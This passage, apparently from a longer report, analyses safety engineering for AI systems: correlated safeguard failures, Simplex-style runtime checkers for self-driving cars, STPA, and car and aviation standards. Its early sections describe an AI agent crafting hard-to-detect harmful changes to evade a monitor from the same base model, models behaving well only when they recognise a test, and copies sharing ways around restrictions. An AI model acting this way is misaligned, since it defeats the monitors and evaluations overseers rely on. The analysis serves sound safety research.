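0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

This is 25 times as high, although each safeguard is as good as before. The next table varies the conditional probability and adds a fourth safeguard of the same kind.

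| Chance that each later safeguard fails once the earlier ones have | All three fail | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.0027 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.0512 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the company knows only that each safeguard fails 10% of the time, the strongest claim it can make is the upper bound in the last row. The range from 0.001 to 0.1 comes entirely from the first column, so that is the estimate to improve. Lowering the monitor's average miss rate may not reduce the joint probability, because the monitor could halve that rate by catching more of the changes that the agent already avoids.

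Testers could easily detect the dependence with 1,000 staged opportunities for harm, provided that these resemble real ones. All three safeguards would fail together about once if their failures were independent and about 25 times in the second case.

### Safeguards with the same base model

The conditional probability can be 0.5 even if the safeguards share nothing but the difficulty of their task. Suppose 20% of harmful changes are hard to recognise. Each safeguard fails on half of these, independently of the other safeguards, and handles all other harmful changes correctly. Each then fails on 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of the harmful changes, and all three fail on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Eckhardt and Lee made the same argument about programs.

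In practice, the safeguards may have much more in common. Training a base model on a large body of text is expensive, so developers usually train copies of one further for particular jobs. If the agent, the monitor and the evaluator all come from the same base model, their failures on the hard changes are no longer independent. Suppose the base model learned from thousands of web pages that an insecure way of storing passwords is normal. The agent writes code that way, the monitor does not flag it, and the evaluator approves it. If all three fail on the same half of the hard changes, the joint probability is 0.1, and the monitor and evaluator add no protection.

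Using base models from different companies removes the shared weights, but the companies may have trained on the same web pages, and models from different developers share errors. Developers can also add dependence later, for instance by training the monitor on examples the agent's model labelled. All three safeguards may also read the same files, so one misleading comment in the code can cause all three to fail.

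A monitor built from the agent's base model may still be useful. It has different instructions and further training, and a model asked to look for security flaws may find one that it would have introduced while doing another task. The conditional probability could therefore be well below 1, but the company has to measure it for its own combination of models.

The comparison with pumps is also limited because an AI system, unlike a pump, can choose to act when its backup is weak. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system can discover and exploit ways to fail that nobody knew about, so component failure rates are not enough. Suppose an agent tries to get a harmful change past the other two safeguards and makes only changes that are hard to recognise. Even if the monitor and evaluator fail independently on these changes, both will fail 25% of the time, not the 1% obtained by multiplying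 their average failure rates. An agent built from the same base model as the monitor may be especially good at making such changes, because what looks harmless to one is likely to look harmless to the other.

### Models that recognise tests

The 1,000 staged opportunities are useful only if the agent behaves as it would in real work. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper raised the concern that models may be aware of being evaluated. Wisakanto and colleagues likewise note that finding a system's weaknesses by attacking it is increasingly difficult when the model can detect a test and adapt to it.

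Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in a task it recognises as a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, 10,000 tests will produce about 20 failures, a rate of 0.2%. In real use the rate is 2%, ten times as high. A million tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.2%. Testers could correct the estimate if they knew what share of tests the model recognised, but that share is hard to measure. If it were 99%, the true rate would be a hundred times the measured one.

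This can happen without the model deceiving anyone. Developers may have trained it on many artificial exercises with safe answers, so it has learned to be careful with anything that looks like an exercise. Tests can also overestimate the probability of failure, if a model takes more risks in a task that it treats as unreal. In either case, the fault tree needs the probability of failure in use, which the tests don't measure. More realistic tests help, as does checking a sample of the model's real work, though some of the harm may already have happened by then.

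The same problem affects attempts to combine many tests into one measure. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines tests to measure the risk that an AI system permanently escapes human control. It reports that this risk varies systematically across 13 leading models, and that differences in capability alone do not explain the variation. The finding is useful if the models behave in the tests as they would elsewhere. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would get too low a risk score, and there are no records of lasting loss of control to check the scores against.

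### Copies that work together

Developers can run many copies of one model at once. Copies that receive the same input tend to make the same mistakes, which is the dependence already described. Copies that can communicate may also change one another's behaviour. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that interactions between AI systems can produce behaviour that is hard to predict by studying each system alone.

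Suppose that 100 copies each have a 1% chance per day of finding a way around a restriction. If they work separately, one copy a day gets around it on average. Now suppose that any copy that finds a way tells the others, and they all use it. The chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

On 63% of days, all 100 copies get around the restriction, so the average number that do so each day rises from one to 63. A single copy tested alone would get around it 1% of the time in both cases.

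Even the bounds that hold without independence give a wrong result if the analyst uses the 1% from the isolated test. They would put the chance that two given copies both get around the restriction at no more than 0.01, but the actual chance is 0.63. The bounds are still valid, but they require each copy's actual probability, which communication has raised to 0.63.

An analyst can calculate how two pumps that share a load affect each other, but AI agents can pass on a password, a plan or a mistaken belief, and each of these may change the other agents' behaviour in a different way. Testing the whole group would include these effects, but the result would apply only to groups of about the same size, with the same tools and ways of communicating.

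## Drawing the analysis boundary around the model

An analyst who cannot divide a model into useful parts can still divide the product around it. Engineers chose the sensors, the brakes and the connections between them, so these parts have functions and interfaces that a fault tree can use. For the car with a camera and a radar, dividing the product this way was enough to show that the radar added no protection, because it could trigger braking only for objects that the network had confirmed. The obvious fix is a second channel that works even when the network is wrong.

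### A simple checker for a complicated model

In runtime assurance, a simple, verifiable component monitors one that is too complicated to verify, and overrides it when necessary. Lui Sha pioneered the idea for control systems under the name Simplex. A high-performance controller runs the system until it approaches an unsafe state, and then a simpler controller takes over.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a self-driving car that may overlook obstacles. The car's machine learning layer is a network called TransFuser++, which turns data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) into detected objects, lane positions and driving commands. The safety layer is a conventional program that groups lidar points into obstacles. It can check whether the network has missed something in the car's way, and brake if so,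 although it can't distinguish a pedestrian from a bin.

This program comes with a guarantee. It detects every obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The program is then certain to detect a child 0.9 metres tall from 40 metres away, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only from 10 metres. If the brakes respond at once and slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, it can stop within 40 metres from 79 km/h, but within 10 metres only from 39 km/h. The safe speed therefore depends on the lowest obstacle that the designers want to cover.

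In an earlier version, Perception Simplex, the safety layer can only stop the car. It may do so for a vehicle parked beside the lane, because it doesn't know where the lanes are. Bansal and colleagues add two links between the layers:

- The safety layer sends the position of the overlooked obstacle to the machine learning layer and asks for a new plan. It checks that plan and brakes if the plan is still unsafe.
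- The machine learning layer sends lane positions to the safety layer, which brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest.

Requesting a new plan is safe as long as the check is sound and a safe action is always available, because the safety layer checks every plan. Using the network's lane positions is riskier, because an error by the network can then mislead the program that is supposed to catch its errors.

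### How an error can reach the checker

To analyse this risk, Bansal and colleagues use a graph that generalises a fault tree. Each function of the car is a node, and an arrow runs from one function to another that depends on it. A fault passes along an arrow with some probability, whereas in their earlier fault tree it always passed. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane detection fault reaches the car's final driving command, f₂ the probability that an obstacle detection fault reaches that command if nothing stops it, and f₃ the probability that a lane detection fault misleads the safety layer. The table gives the probability of a faulty driving command.

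| Faulty function | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

With invented values of 0.2 for f₁, 0.9 for f₂ and 0.5 for f₃, the last row becomes 0.92, 0.20 and 0.56. The risk nearly triples in this example, from 0.20 to 0.56, although Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal.

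They also prove that the safety layer must not use any function on which the obstacle detector depends. If one program removed noise from the sensor data for both, a fault in it could make the network and the safety layer miss the same obstacle, just as a failed power supply stopped both pumps. The safety layer may use lane detection because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other, which is all that "independent" means in the proof.

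Statistical independence is a stronger condition. Both outputs come from one network and the same sensor data, so glare could spoil both. Suppose the network overlooks 1% of obstacles and gets the lanes wrong in 1% of scenes. If these errors are independent, the lanes are right for 99% of the overlooked obstacles, and the guarantee covers those cases. If half of the overlooked obstacles are in scenes with wrong lanes, the guarantee covers only 50%. In the other half, the safety layer may locate an obstacle correctly but place it in the neighbouring lane and fail to brake, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked.

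Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, like a car with faulty brakes, because it could drift into oncoming traffic. The comparison is fair for a lasting fault. But half a second of wrong lane positions may not cause a crash on an empty road, and is much more dangerous if it also keeps the car from braking for an obstacle.

The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. The network and the safety layer both use lidar, so a lidar fault could affect both. The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian walking across the road, and Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

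They tested the lane link in a driving simulator, on empty roads in clear daylight, and assumed that the lane positions were correct. To make the network overlook an obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded when no obstacle was present. They ran each design ten times with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with one beside it.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
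|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 7 |

TransFuser++ cannot take an obstacle's position as an instruction, so the researchers tested replanning with another planner in a different simulator. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. No test included both links. The results support the claim that lane positions prevent needless stops, but they can't show how often lane and obstacle detection fail together, because the researchers introduced every fault themselves.

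### What engineers must show about a checker

With a checker in place, a collision happens only if the network overlooks the obstacle and the checker fails to stop the car. If engineers can show that the checker fails in at most one dangerous encounter in 10,000, that limit holds however bad the network is.

However, the checker's failures have to include every situation outside its guarantee. If it might fail whenever someone crosses the road, and 5% of dangerous encounters involve someone crossing, the limit is no better than 0.05. A stronger claim requires joint tests, as it does for two detectors. Engineers also have to rule out shared sensors, power supplies and preprocessing, or give each its own event in the tree. They also need a safe action that is always available, and stopping is usually possible for a car but not for an aircraft in flight.

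*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a monitor called FAME as a safety mechanism of this kind for car makers. The monitor detects failures of an AI component that would otherwise go unnoticed and switches the product to a safe state. The safety argument depends on the share of failures the monitor catches, and it can catch only violations of rules that somebody has written. Engineers can write such a rule for an obstacle in the car's path, but no comparably simple rule determines whether an answer to a legal question is correct.

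### Looking for unsafe commands instead of broken parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to find out which rules a product needs. Nancy Leveson, who had worked on fault trees for software in 1983, built it on the idea that accidents result from inadequate control rather than from chains of component failures. *RL-STPA* (2026) divides the method into five steps, which might go as follows for a car that brakes for pedestrians:

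1. Define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system. The loss is an injured person, and the hazard is a car too close to someone to stop in time.
2. Draw the control structure. A braking controller sends commands to the brakes and receives feedback from the pedestrian detector and the speed sensor. The driver can override it.
3. Find the unsafe control actions by asking four questions about each command.
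4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.
5. Turn the findings into safety requirements.

For the command "brake", the third step might give:

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if the controller does not give the command? | It does not brake for a person in the car's path |
| What if it gives the command? | It brakes hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind |
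| What if the timing or order is wrong? | It starts to brake when the person is already too close |
| What if the duration is wrong? | It releases the brakes while the person is still in danger |

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that the analyst waits until the loss scenarios to ask why the controller would act this way and whether a safeguard exists. For the last row, suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked van. The detector reports only visible people, and after a second without a report, the tracking program deletes the pedestrian so that its list does not fill up with people who have left. The controller then treats the path as clear and releases the brakes, and the pedestrian steps out in front of the van. A suitable requirement would be to drive slowly past any place where a recently detected person could be hidden.

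The main argument for STPA over FMEA is that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers intended, as in this scenario. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), older methods aim to predict accidents from isolated component failures, while many current safety problems come from unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. An FMEA of the car could have caught the problem, but only if the analyst had thought of hidden people while writing the function column and included remembering them in the tracker's specified function. With STPA, the analyst directly considers what happens if braking ends too soon.

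STPA also covers ordinary failures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a category of scenarios where the controller gives the right command but the system does not carry it out properly, for instance because the road is icy.

STPA is a worst-case analysis and does not give probabilities. A scenario that happens every week and one that happens once in a century can both lead to a requirement, and the analysis does not show whether a detector meets a numerical limit. Engineers can estimate probabilities separately. According to *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), the car safety standard ISO 21448 recommends using STPA with cause tree analysis (an adaptation of the fault tree) and statistics on how often triggering conditions occur. For the hidden pedestrian, engineers would count how often people walk behind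 parked vehicles near a moving car.

STPA also needs a control structure to analyse. If one network turns camera images directly into braking and steering, then detection, tracking and planning all sit in a single box of that structure. The analyst can still list the unsafe braking commands, but most of the causal scenarios end with "the network gives the wrong command", as the fault tree did. *RL-STPA* acknowledges that STPA's steps fit engineered components and need reinterpretation for a trained controller.

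An AI agent that can run any program poses a similar problem, because "run a command" is a single control action that can do almost anything. The four questions become useful once the analyst divides that action by effect, such as deleting files, sending messages or spending money.

### Products with several learned models

Some products contain many learned models with visible boundaries between them. Baidu's self-driving system Apollo had 18, as Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) note in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*. These boundaries are real, since different teams can train and replace the models separately, but nobody can specify exactly what each model should output.

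Kästner and colleagues discuss an image captioning system from earlier research. One model lists the objects in a picture with confidence scores, a second writes 500 plausible sentences from the list, and a third picks the sentence that best fits the picture. For one picture, the system chose "A blender sitting on top of a cake". There was no blender, but the first model had reported one with low confidence. The second had written the odd sentence and ranked it 108th, and the third had still picked it. In an FMEA, it is unclear which model's failure this is. With a tax program, an engineer could find the faulty part by checking each part's output against the rules.

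Another picture shows a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The system captioned it "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, the caption became worse and included a person who wasn't there. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the correction gave the glasses more weight, and that the language model rated a person with glasses as more plausible than a teddy bear with glasses. The system is therefore not coherent, and neither are the networks whose answers improved when researchers removed attention heads.

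Models may also learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs. Suppose a detector reports every distance 10% too short, so that a pedestrian 20 metres away appears to be at 18. A planner trained on these reports learns to add the missing distance back. The company then installs a more accurate detector, which reports 20 metres, and the planner treats this as 22.2. The car starts braking 2.2 metres too late, even though the new detector did better in its own tests and nobody changed the planner.

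One captioning system is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on one another's output, which provides newer evidence of such compensation, though inside a single network. An engineer who replaces a learned part therefore has to retest the whole product, including the cases that worked before.

Designers can limit such interactions by combining the models' outputs with a simple rule. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a car in which several components each output a speed and the car drives at the lowest. The car goes too fast only if every output is too high (an AND gate), and needlessly slowly if any output is too low (an OR gate). Lowering one output can never raise the car's speed, so if the components do not influence one another, this part of the system is coherent whatever happens inside the models. The components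 can still make the same error, and on a motorway the lowest speed is not always the safest.

### What the car standards ask for

Car makers work with two main safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, whether random or systematic. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a product that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that can't see through fog. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both to AI. A boundary around the model also separates standards, because according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the AI system and its models come under ISO/PAS 8800, while the complete vehicle function and the parts without AI stay under ISO 26262.

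ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements, as Hawkins (2025) explains in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. This wording lets a developer treat a network as one part if no useful division exists, but one annex covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks.

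Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) lists fault trees, FMEA, STPA and Bayesian networks among the techniques in the document's chapter on safety analysis. Ansys, which sells software for such analyses, treats the AI component as a black box when applying them and uses process FMEA for the data.

Hawkins uses a traffic sign detector as an example. Vehicle engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, and then derive requirements for the network, which must detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of one and locate it to within 1.2 metres of its true position. As with the runway signs, testers have to check the limit on missed signs as well as the requirements derived from it.

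ISO leaves the analysis of vehicle hazards to the other standards. This assumes that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this assumption is false for level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and may ask the driver to take over. The objection is serious because a network can meet its error rate and still be unsafe if the rate was wrong.

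If a design relies on two elements being independent, Part 9 of ISO 26262 requires the developer to look for common causes that could disable both and for failures of one that could spread to the other. The usual candidates are shared power, hardware and design errors. For two learned detectors, it would be sensible to add shared training data, labelling instructions and base models.

ISO/PAS 8800 may soon change. ISO has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026, although two preliminary revision projects are marked "abandoned".

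### General and aviation guidance

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) applies to all industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop safety functions, and runtime assurance, in which a safety function without AI guards equipment controlled by AI. As a technical report, it offers guidance and imposes no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. It was still current in August 2026. A more formal successor, TS 22440, is in preparation, and the comment period for its third part, on application examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

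Aviation has more to change, because its software standards expect developers to trace code back to written requirements. Machine learning instead infers functions from data, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) note in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. The committee's first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), concluded that the existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

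The committee's main document, ED-324 (also called ARP6983), is a process standard for developing and certifying aircraft products that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Around then, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, though EUROCAE had given a target of the end of 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or shares tasks with them.
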